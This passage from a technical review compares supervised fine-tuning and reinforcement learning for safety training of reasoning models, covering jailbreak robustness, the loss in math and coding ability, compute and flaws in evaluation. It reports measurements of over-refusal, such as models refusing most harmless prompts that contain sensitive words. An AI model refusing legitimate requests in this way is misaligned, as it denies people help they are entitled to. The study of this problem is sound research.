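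STAR-1 did better on the PAIR prompts at every size, and GRPO did better on WildJailbreak. If GRPO used the same prompt pool as SAVeR², its training included collected jailbreaks, which would help especially on WildJailbreak. But STAR-1's leads are small. The two papers also report the same math and coding scores for the 14-billion-parameter GRPO model, which suggests that they tested the same model. Yet its WildJailbreak score is 95.2% in one paper and 100% in the other, so gaps of a few points between recipes may come from the testing procedure.

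### The claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

The expectation that RL copes better with new situations comes in large part from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments did not involve safety. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model navigated city streets. It learned to give compass directions such as "north", and the test asked for relative ones such as "left". Each prompt stated the rule that applied.

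Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL. The RL runs used PPO and let the model revise its answers after feedback from an automatic checker. The table shows accuracy under the rule the model had not trained on.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
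| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved every score, while further SFT lowered them all. Navigation scores fell especially far with SFT, probably because the model kept giving compass directions regardless of what the prompt asked for. RL raised card game scores by only three to four points.

Changing the rule in these tasks makes the memorized answer wrong, whereas in jailbreak tests the right response to a harmful request disguised in a new way is usually still to refuse. A model that has memorized refusals can therefore do very well on unseen attacks, and its overfitting will show up as refusals of harmless prompts.

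Liu and colleagues ran a test much closer to a change of rule. They took 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had a language model write a harmless version of each that kept the sensitive words but changed the purpose. The standard GRPO model defended against 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. It had learned to react to the words, the kind of failure Chu and colleagues attribute to SFT. GRPO with DeShortcut-Align refused 32.7% of the harmless prompts and was almost as safe on the harmful ones, though its training included harmless versions made in the same way.

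The reward penalized needless refusals, so the reward alone didn't cause the over-refusal. But the standard run probably contained no harmless prompts on which to apply the penalty. When Liu and colleagues removed the added harmless prompts from their own method, over-refusal rose from 31% to 70%. They didn't run the paired test on an SFT model, so it can't show whether SFT or RL makes a model rely more on sensitive words.

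SFT also generalizes to some unseen attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that training on plain prompts made models safer on adversarial ones, and vice versa, although a mix of both worked best. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), SFT on examples that teach a model to act in a safe role gave much better protection than standard SFT against attacks outside the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) starts from the premise that RL usually generalizes better, and filters SFT's training data to try to close the gap.

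The best safety evidence for Chu and colleagues' claim comes from the TARS and DeShortcut-Align studies, where standard SFT failed against PAIR far more often than RL. Learning from fresh responses doesn't seem to be enough to produce this advantage, since OPSA also learns from them and did no better than ThinkSafe against PAIR. RealSafe-R1's results suggest that RL isn't necessary either, at least if the developer accepts heavy over-refusal.

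## What each recipe does to mathematics and coding

Besides causing over-refusal, safety training can reduce performance on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, a loss known as the safety tax. Many researchers expect the loss to be smaller with RL than with SFT. In the most direct comparison it was, but RL's average advantage was only 0.4 and 1.4 points for the two models tested. Switching between SFT datasets changed the average by as much as eight points. The loss probably occurs because training moves a model away from its own way of writing, although high learning rates may explain much of it. There is too little evidence on coding to rank the methods.

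### The first measurement of the tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "safety tax" for reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned three Qwen-based models with 32 billion parameters, making five passes over 1,000 harmful prompts. One dataset, sampled from SafeChain, had long reasoning traces. The other, DirectRefusal, paired every prompt with the same short thought followed by a refusal. These results are for s1.1-32B.

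| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before learning long reasoning | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| + SFT on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| + SFT on SafeChain sample | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful responses, but it lowered the model's average on the three tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The original Qwen model had scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason at length. A model trained on the same short thought thousands of times may stop reasoning at length about mathematics too. The SafeChain sample halved harmful responses and lowered the average by seven points.

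The tax also depended on the model. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of the R1-Distill model by one point, that of s1.1 by seven, and that of a third model, LIMO, by eight, without making LIMO any safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain's traces were more familiar to the R1-Distill model because another R1-Distill model had written them. But the R1-Distill model's harmful-response rate also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the training may have changed it less.

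### Conflicting scores for SafeChain and STAR-1

Huang and colleagues' results contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding that training on SafeChain largely preserves ability. The prompts may explain the difference. More than half of the full SafeChain dataset consists of harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers, whereas Huang and colleagues' sample contained only harmful requests.

Jiang and colleagues also trained on GPT-3.5's answers to the same instructions. The 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model then gave safe responses to 95.2% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 53.4% after SafeChain training. However, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, while with SafeChain it was 39.6%. GPT-3.5's answers had no reasoning traces, so the score may have fallen because the model learned to skip the reasoning it needed for programming, rather than because the text came from another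 model.

Studies disagree on whether SafeChain raises or lowers coding scores. Testing the same 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, Jiang and colleagues measured a rise from 39.0% to 63.4%, while Wang and colleagues measured 73.8% both before and after training. *R1-ACT* (In et al., 2025) reports a fall from 77.4% to 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues' results nearly match those in *R1-ACT* for the trained model but differ by 38 points for the untrained one. Jiang and colleagues applied a repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing tokens, in their coding tests, and this may have lowered the untrained model's score.

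AIME scores were no steadier. When In and colleagues told models to decide whether each request was harmful before responding, the SafeChain model's score rose from 5 to 14 of the 30 problems, while the untrained model's fell from 13 to 8. An instruction about harm should have little effect on competition mathematics, so chance probably explains much of these changes.

STAR-1 reports little loss in reasoning ability from safety training. Wang and colleagues trained five R1-Distill models and averaged each model's scores on five reasoning tests. The average fell by one to three points for the four smaller models and rose by 1.3 for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. MATH500 scores changed by at most two points. HumanEval scores fell by 0.6 to 5.5 points for the four smaller models and rose by 7.4 for the largest.

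Harmless examples helped a little here too. Wang and colleagues added up to 915 of them to STAR-1 and retrained the 7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. The average reasoning score rose from 56.3% to 57.2%, which recovered nearly half of the drop caused by training on STAR-1. The share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### SFT and RL on the same prompts

*Beyond SFT* (Jinghan Jia, Nathalie Baracaldo and Sijia Liu) makes the most direct comparison of SFT and RL. Both methods used STAR-1's prompts. The SFT models learned from R1's traces and answers, while the RL models wrote their own and learned from a general-purpose reward model's scores. The RL algorithm was REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, avoids training a second network to predict rewards.

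They also tested SFT on SafeChain and on R2D-R1, another set of safety reasoning traces. Their preference baseline was contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), which learns from contrasts between safe and unsafe reasoning. CPO used R2D-R1, so the fair comparison is with SFT on that dataset.

Two tests measured safety. AttaQ covers seven kinds of harm, and a reward model scores the responses from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench covers 314 kinds of risk, and GPT-4o judges how often the model refuses. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

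| Model and training | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, untrained | 49.24 | 46.30 | 30.52 | 92.00 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 47.54 | 46.88 | 31.87 | 91.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 48.48 | 42.60 | 28.64 | 91.05 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 46.53 | 39.64 | 29.38 | 86.80 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| CPO, R2D-R1 | 47.85 | 41.67 | 27.86 | 90.75 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
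| RL, STAR-1 prompts | 49.68 | 49.53 | 32.14 | 92.30 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 59.53 | 74.22 | 40.57 | 96.40 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 59.79 | 74.69 | 42.55 | 95.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 57.01 | 67.60 | 39.06 | 95.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 51.83 | 60.05 | 36.04 | 91.70 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| CPO, R2D-R1 | 53.54 | 68.33 | 42.29 | 95.55 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| RL, STAR-1 prompts | 58.33 | 75.16 | 44.11 | 96.40 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

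RL produced the safest model in both families, but SFT on STAR-1 did not lower the average reasoning score in either. The R1-Distill model averaged 54.5% on the four reasoning tests both before and after SFT, and 55.9% after RL. Qwen3-8B averaged 67.7% before training, 68.1% after SFT and 68.5% after RL, though it scored higher on GPQA after SFT than after RL.

The AIME scores are less noisy than those in most of these studies. They are consistent with averaging over 64 answers per problem, which would keep the standard error from sampling to about one point. The R1-Distill model's 3.2-point gain on AIME 2024 after RL is therefore probably more than sampling noise, though a second training run might give a different result.

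The choice of SFT data mattered much more than the choice between SFT and RL. On Qwen3-8B, SFT on R2D-R1 gave a reasoning average of 59.9%, about eight points below SFT on STAR-1. SFT on SafeChain lowered the average to 64.7% and made the model less safe. CPO on the same R2D-R1 data scored five points higher than SFT and produced a safer model, so a preference signal may reduce the loss in reasoning performance when the examples are poor.

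For SFT, Jia and colleagues also halved Wang and colleagues' learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and doubled the batch size, which meant about 20 updates instead of 40. This lighter training could explain both why SFT did not reduce ability and why RL did better than SFT on safety.

AIR-Bench rewards refusal, and Jia and colleagues report no test on harmless requests that look harmful. They also acknowledge running no targeted adversarial attacks. RL's lead on AIR-Bench, 0.66 against 0.59 on the R1-Distill model, could therefore come partly from refusing more often, and it may not hold under attacks such as GCG or PAIR.

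#### Granite and unfamiliar traces

SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of a third model, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the R1-Distill model. RL raised Granite's score by a little over 0.05.

Jia and colleagues suspected that R1's traces were unfamiliar to Granite, which has a different architecture and different training data. To check, they took the 60% of tokens in each STAR-1 example to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities and averaged their negative log probabilities. The averages were consistently lower for the R1-Distill model than for Granite, so the traces were more predictable for R1-Distill. But Granite also started with a higher safety score and had less to gain. The experiment concerns only safety, so it doesn't show whether unfamiliar traces damage mathematics.

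#### Uncertainty at turning points

To see how training changed the R1-Distill model's reasoning, Jia and colleagues measured its uncertainty at "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively", words that often signal a change of direction. They had the untrained model write the reasoning, fed that text to all three versions, and calculated the entropy of each version's prediction at those words. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and rises as it spreads probability over more options.

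| Version | Entropy on harmful AttaQ prompts | Entropy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| SFT | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| RL | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more decisive about harmful requests but still lets it explore several solutions in mathematics. They link SFT's lower entropy on AIME to worse reasoning. But the SFT model scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than the untrained model, so the lower entropy did not visibly hurt its accuracy. A simpler reading is that RL changed the model's behaviour on mathematics less than SFT did.

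### Why RL might forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that RL preserves old abilities because it finds solutions close to the original model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. For each task they used the same prompts for SFT and GRPO, then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval. GRPO had no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point.

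Another study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping scores on old benchmarks. This reduces the risk that a poorly chosen learning rate skews the comparison, a safeguard the TARS study lacked. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss on the old benchmarks, while SFT matched RL on the new skill only by losing a good deal on the old benchmarks, especially after training on mathematics.

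A small experiment with images of handwritten digits shows why. The network had to identify whether a digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives 60% of its probability to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to odd digits. Scaling up the two correct answers in proportion gives 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". Labelling every even image "8" would be just as correct, but it would cut the probability of "4" from 60% to zero. KL(π, π₀), where π₀ is the original network and π the trained one, is log 1.25 (about 0.22) in the first case and log 5 (about 1.61) in the second.

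Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying conditions, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL(π, π₀). The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀, π), measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. KL(π, π₀) explained 93% in the digit experiment.

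Changes in the parameters predicted forgetting much less well, explaining 34% to 58% of the variation. How far SFT could move the parameters in the TARS study is therefore only weak evidence about why that model lost its mathematical ability.

SFT can also keep a model close to the original. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels required the least change to the model and ran SFT on those. This caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL.

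A further experiment on the science task separated the effect of the responses' source from the effect of negative examples. One method rewarded correct responses and ignored wrong ones, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, and it behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method, learned from both good and bad responses that came from outside the model and behaved like ordinary SFT. So the model retained more when it learned from its own responses, whether or not it also learned from wrong ones.

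*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that SFT causes more forgetting than RL, though theory alone doesn't settle which should forget more. SFT encourages a model to cover every kind of response in the data, while RL tends to concentrate on a few. In simulations with bell curves, SFT could forget less than RL when the starting distribution had one peak, but RL forgot less when it had several, which is probably closer to a language model.

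Shenfeld and colleagues did not test any safety tasks, and safety training may require larger changes to a model. By the formula in the ThinkSafe study, a model that responds safely half the time must change by at least about 0.69 (log 2), while one that responds safely 1% of the time must change by at least 4.6. Even a method that finds the nearest safe model could therefore disturb other abilities.

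### Rewriting the teacher's examples

If a teacher's text causes the safety tax, having the student rewrite that text should reduce the tax. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked the model to express each trace and answer in its own words, and kept the original if the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or included comments about the rewriting task. They then ran ordinary SFT on the original and rewritten datasets with the same settings.

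The comparison includes the R1-ACT dataset as well as DirectRefusal and STAR-1. Each R1-ACT trace restates the request, assesses whether it is harmful, and then either works on an answer or ends with a fixed sentence. In the table, the reasoning average covers GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and the safety average covers three sets of harmful prompts.

| Training data | Reasoning average, original → rewritten | MATH500, original → rewritten | Safe responses, original → rewritten |
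|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% → 48.7% | 10.2% → 65.6% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% → 44.1% | 54.3% → 64.4% | 98.4% → 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% → 42.3% | 20.0% → 59.0% | 98.4% → 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model had a reasoning average of 57.8%, scored 81.4% on MATH500 and gave safe responses 38.3% of the time. Rewriting the training data recovered much of the lost ability and reduced safety only slightly. It also helped s1.1-32B, whose reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data but only to 60.1% with the rewritten version.

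However, rewriting changes more than who wrote the examples. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought in every example, and R1-ACT relies heavily on fixed phrases, so the student's versions may have helped by making the examples longer and more varied. STAR-1's traces were already varied, and rewriting them raised the average by only 3.4 points, although MATH500 improved by ten points. If unfamiliar authorship were the main problem, rewriting STAR-1 should have helped more.

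Xie and colleagues also tested different numbers of examples. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 but replaced all the originals with rewrites, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and 29.0% figures both seem to be for 600 original examples, so results may vary by as much as 13 points between runs, but the 37-point gain from rewriting is much larger.

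Their evidence that drift from the original model causes the loss is weaker. They compared each trained model's MATH500 responses with the untrained model's and found that models with less similar responses scored lower, but a model that has stopped solving mathematics problems will write different solutions anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring divergence on the new task instead of the old ones.

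The test conditions may also exaggerate the loss of ability. Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning trace. In their tests, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH500, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured 65.2% for the same model. A change in response length or answer format could therefore look like a loss of mathematical ability.

### Telling the explanations apart

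The two explanations overlap, since training on a teacher's text can itself move a model away from its starting point. But they lead to different predictions about SFT on text the model wrote itself. If unfamiliar text is the problem, this kind of SFT should reduce ability no more than RL does. If learning from a reward offers extra protection, RL should still preserve more ability than this kind of SFT.

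Shenfeld and colleagues' science experiment supports the first prediction outside safety, and safety results mostly agree with it. The PolicyAlign study found that self-distillation preserved general ability as well as GRPO did. Fu and colleagues report that SafeChain, which trains on another model's text, did worst on average at both safety and reasoning. ThinkSafe came next, and OPSA, which trains on the model's own fresh responses, did best.

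A decisive safety experiment would train copies of one model on STAR-1's prompts in four ways: SFT on R1's traces, SFT on the student's rewrites of those traces, SFT on the student's own safe responses, and RL. Researchers would tune each method separately, compare models matched on safety and over-refusal, and plot lost ability against divergence from the original model. If all four methods fell on the same curve, as SFT and RL did in the digit experiment, the choice of method would affect ability only through how far it moved the model from the original.

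Existing studies can't replace this experiment because their settings differ too much. SFT on STAR-1 did not reduce overall performance in Jia and colleagues' tests, but it lowered s1.1-7B's average by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, a different model and different benchmarks.

Another experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that gentle training on familiar text may avoid most of the loss in reasoning without any RL. They trained a small set of added parameters (QLoRA) on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, at one-fifth of their usual learning rate. The model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above the untrained model. With the original data and the same settings, it averaged 58.0% on reasoning, but safety did not improve.

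SFT on only ten STAR-1 examples was enough to teach s1.1-7B to refuse. It gave safe responses 98.2% of the time, almost the same as with 1,000 examples. But it also refused harmless prompts far too often, answering only 30.2% of those in XSTest, down from 100% before training.

### Coding

Most of the evidence above concerns mathematics. Huang and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and the TARS team ran no coding tests. Sun and colleagues provide the fullest coding comparison, using R1-Distill models. Each cell gives the scores for the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

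| Training | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% / 39.8% / 50.0% | 65.2% / 89.6% / 88.4% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 13.9% / 36.1% / 45.8% | 63.4% / 83.5% / 79.9% |
| PPO | 12.7% / 31.3% / 45.2% | 64.0% / 84.8% / 93.9% |
| GRPO | 13.3% / 34.9% / 49.4% | 67.7% / 84.8% / 89.0% |
| TARS | 15.7% / 33.7% / 48.8% | 68.3% / 89.6% / 85.4% |
| SAVeR² | 13.9% / 33.7% / 51.2% | 72.0% / 90.2% / 90.2% |

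STAR-1 lowered the average of all six scores by 3.9 points, PPO by 2.4 and GRPO by 1.2. The average favours RL, but RL did not do better at every model size. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score, STAR-1 by the least.

The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 166 problems and one answer per problem. Each problem would then be worth 0.6 points, and STAR-1's lead over GRPO at 7 billion parameters would be two problems. Chance alone could shift a single score by three or four points. The DeShortcut-Align study reports the same GRPO scores for the two larger models, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

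SAVeR² tries to prevent safety training from reducing reasoning performance by correcting the gradient. When the safety gradient g conflicts with the reasoning gradient h, an uncorrected update would lower reasoning performance by about −η(g · h), where η is the learning rate. The correction limits the remaining drop to a proven upper bound that grows with η².

That guarantee applies to tasks like those in the reasoning training data, and coding ability still declined. The 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model scored six points lower on LiveCodeBench than the model it was trained from. In the ablation, leaving out the mathematics and coding data lowered the score by another 3.6 points, while leaving out the gradient correction lowered it by 1.2 points, or two problems. Most of the limited protection therefore seems to come from continued training on mathematics and coding.

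HumanEval and LiveCodeBench also cover only short, self-contained problems, so they don't measure whether safety training affects a model's ability to find a bug in a large program or make a change that spans several files.

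## How compute, data, tuning and grading affect the verdict

The choice of data and training settings can matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO beats one supervised recipe by 14 points and loses to another by 11. Which method appears to use more compute depends on whether the teacher model's compute is included. Graders and chance matter most when two recipes score within a few points of each other, as they often do.

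### Compute

In the TARS study, Kim and colleagues trained both the SFT and GRPO models on 48,000 responses, counting repeats. The SFT model trained three times on each of 16,000 responses written by DeepSeek-R1. The GRPO model wrote 48,000 new responses itself, and the reward function scored each one.

A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to read or write a token, and about six to train on it. The student has about 1.5 billion parameters. R1 has 671 billion but uses only about 37 billion for each token. The table gives rough compute estimates relative to the training updates, which are set to 1. It treats all responses as equally long and leaves out the reward models and the shared warm start.

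| Work | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training updates | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Writing responses | 2.7 (R1) | 0.3 (student) |
| Running the reference model | none | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.7 | 1.7 |

GRPO used about 1.7 times as much compute as SFT when only the student's work is counted. When the work of the teacher, R1, is included, SFT used more than twice as much as GRPO. A developer who downloads a finished dataset such as STAR-1 can ignore the teacher's compute, but a comparison of how much each method achieves with a given amount of compute has to include it.

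The number of operations also predicts running time poorly, because a model generates a response one token at a time but can train on the whole response at once. This probably helps explain why GRPO took about seven times as long as ThinkSafe in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

Training runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of compute. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports three ways of running 640 updates of SFT on mathematics traces, all starting from Qwen3-14B-Base.

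| Examples | Passes | Batch size | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% |
| About 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% |
| About 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% |

The first two schedules process the same number of examples, and repeating a small set worked better than training once on a large one. Training three times on the same R1 responses therefore did not necessarily disadvantage SFT in the TARS study. The third schedule processes eight times as many examples as the others with the same number of updates.

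In many other studies, the imbalance favours RL. Chen and colleagues' GRPO models trained on hundreds of times as many responses as STAR-1 contains, and the InvThink team gave SFT no extra training time to match its GRPO stage. A fair test would report the compute used by the student, the teacher and the judge separately, and include an SFT run that uses the RL stage's whole compute budget for more or better examples.

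### Prompts, responses and information from the reward

Giving two methods the same prompts still leaves two differences in data: the responses, and whatever the reward adds.

The TARS reward scores harmful and harmless prompts differently, so it gives GRPO a correct label of "harmful" or "harmless" for every prompt. R1 did not have these labels when it wrote the SFT responses. The reward also uses two graders that other developers had already trained to judge responses. This extra information probably helped GRPO improve safety and reduce over-refusal.

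The DPO model and the later SFT model trained on R1's highest-scoring responses both had some of the reward's information, and neither did well. This suggests that this information was not enough by itself, although both runs used high learning rates.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, which used only SFT, offers another reason why choosing the best responses may have failed. Training on safe responses taken directly from R1 did little to improve safety. The team found five risky patterns behind the failure, and correcting them during data generation made models substantially safer. A response with a safe final answer can therefore still be a poor training example. The TARS reward depends only on the answer, so choosing responses by that reward could have kept many traces with harmful reasoning patterns. STAR-1's filter also graded the trace, which may be why R1's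 responses worked better as training data there.

The choice of supervised data can decide which method wins. The scores below, listed by Chen and colleagues, are average safety errors on Qwen3-8B, so lower is better.

| Training | Average safety error |
|---|---|
| SFT on SafeChain | 29.4 |
| SFT on DirectRefusal | 23.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 15.4 |
| SFT on ThinkSafe's self-written data | 4.5 |

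Comparing GRPO only with SafeChain would show a large win for RL, while comparing it only with ThinkSafe would show a large loss. Using a weak or old dataset as the only supervised baseline therefore favours RL. A better control would use the same prompts, labels and reward for both methods. The student would write several responses to each prompt, and SFT would train on those the reward scored highest, while GRPO would train with that reward directly.

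### Tuning and training length

The TARS study is the clearest case of settings that favour RL, because it used a very high learning rate for SFT. Two experiments had the opposite result, with SFT ahead, but neither tested safety reasoning training. One trained a model on mathematics, and the other on classifying conversations.

The mathematics experiment in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* used the same Qwen3-14B-Base model, questions, batch size, maximum response length and number of updates for SFT and GRPO. The GRPO column shows the better of two reward designs on the reasoning tests. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

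| Test | Before | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8% | 95.1% | 86.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 74.4% | 70.9% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 68.9% | 65.9% |

SFT also outperformed GRPO on GPQA, while results on general abilities such as truthfulness were mixed. The team warns against treating these results as a general ranking, because total compute differed and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

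SFT also had the advantage of learning from traces by Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had already learned to reason at length, and the team kept only traces with correct answers. GRPO had to start from a model that solved about one AIME problem in seven. A teacher probably adds less in safety training, because many models can already refuse when told to. The supervised model also became less safe, as the success rate of harmful requests on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. The GRPO comparison includes no safety score.

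The same paper shows that when researchers stop SFT can change the result. The model's LiveCodeBench score had fallen from 37.5% to 14.8% after 20 updates, before later rising to 55.1%. STAR-1's recipe makes about 40 updates, and Jia and colleagues' version made about 20. If safety training causes a similar dip, testing during the dip would make SFT look more damaging than it needs to be.

But the dip may not occur in models that already write long traces, and Jia and colleagues saw no average loss after their short run. Longer training may not fully restore small models' scores. Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9% on MATH500 before training to 42.9% after 40 updates, then rose to 56.2% after 640.

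In the classification experiment, from *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained guard models, which check the messages going into and out of a chatbot, to reason before labelling a message as harmful or harmless. For SFT, they gave R1 the correct labels and had it write traces explaining them. For GRPO, the reward depended on whether the model's label was correct. Both methods therefore used the correct labels, unlike in the TARS study.

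Every GRPO model did worse than its supervised counterpart. The best GRPO run started from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and continued training on difficult ones. It raised the score on one task by 1% but lowered scores on all the others by 1% to 2%, reducing the average F1 score by 1.1%. F1 combines the share of harmful messages that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. More supervised fine-tuning, with extra copies of the difficult examples, raised the average by about 0.5%.

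Poor tuning of GRPO is an unlikely explanation. Sreedhar and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, KL weights from 0 to 0.03, groups of 4 to 16 rollouts, and sampling temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4. Vanishing advantages are also unlikely. The difficult examples were those that a trained guard model labelled correctly in two or three of four attempts, so they should give GRPO plenty of groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

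The differences are small, though. Average F1 had a standard deviation of 0.005 across models trained on four different random sets of 5,000 examples. GRPO lowered average F1 by nearly twice that amount, and more SFT raised it by about that amount. The result also concerns a task with one correct label, which a strong teacher can explain directly. Writing a helpful answer to a borderline request leaves more room for exploration.

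Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Chen and colleagues tried four values for the share of rollouts that Beacon keeps, and apparently chose one using the same benchmarks on which they report its success. They did no such search for the supervised baselines. Researchers can correct for this by giving every method the same number of trial runs, choosing settings on separate prompts, and comparing the best trade-offs each method reaches, as Shenfeld and colleagues did outside safety.

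### Reused baselines and LoRA

Chen and colleagues appear to have copied their supervised baselines from Lee and colleagues' paper. The two papers share 28 rows of results, covering four untrained models and six supervised recipes for each. Of the 224 benchmark scores in those rows, 223 are identical to two decimal places. The remaining score, on AIME 2024, is 43.76% in Chen and colleagues' paper and 43.75% in Lee and colleagues'.

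New training runs would almost never match so closely. Both teams also describe sampling eight answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, so every score should be a multiple of 1/240. A score of 43.75% is 105/240, but no multiple of 1/240 rounds to 43.76%. Chen and colleagues don't say they reran the baselines.

Chen and colleagues trained and tested GRPO and Beacon themselves but reused Lee and colleagues' published scores for the supervised recipes. This is reasonable if the conditions match, and Chen and colleagues did adopt many of the same settings. However, Beacon's AIME scores (72.47%, 74.75%, 51.83% and 48.50%) are impossible with eight answers to each of 30 problems, so either Chen and colleagues tested Beacon differently or the figures contain errors. Reusing the scores could favour either method.

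The reused rows also come from a training setup that may weaken SFT. Lee and colleagues trained only the small set of parameters that LoRA adds, whereas Fu and colleagues updated all the parameters and note that this gives a stronger version of ThinkSafe. The table compares the two versions using each team's own tests, with harmful-response rates averaged over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

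| Model | Harmful responses, LoRA | Harmful responses, all parameters | Change in MATH500, LoRA | Change in MATH500, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6% → 37.4% | 65.9% → 19.0% | −1.1 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% → 22.5% | 49.2% → 13.8% | +0.2 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% → 5.6% | 27.3% → 1.1% | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.0% → 55.9% | 73.3% → 42.0% | +3.1 | −1.7 |
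| R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% → 24.9% | 54.8% → 10.0% | +0.3 | −4.9 |

Training all the parameters made every model safer than LoRA did, but it lowered MATH500 scores by an average of 5.2 points, whereas with LoRA they rose slightly. The same supervised recipe therefore looks less effective for safety and less harmful to mathematical ability when LoRA is used. The comparison isn't exact, because Fu and colleagues used batches eight times as large. The tests differed too. Before safety training, Qwen3-0.6B responded harmfully to 83.2% of HarmBench prompts in Fu and colleagues' tests and 68.4% in Lee and colleagues'.

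LoRA may also explain STAR-1's unusually poor result on the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which made GRPO's lead there look large. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full training, and a short run on 1,000 examples may have left the model almost unchanged.

### Judges that resemble the reward

A judge's mistakes do little harm if they affect every method equally. Let t be the true harmful-response rate, s the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

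t × s + (1 − t) × f

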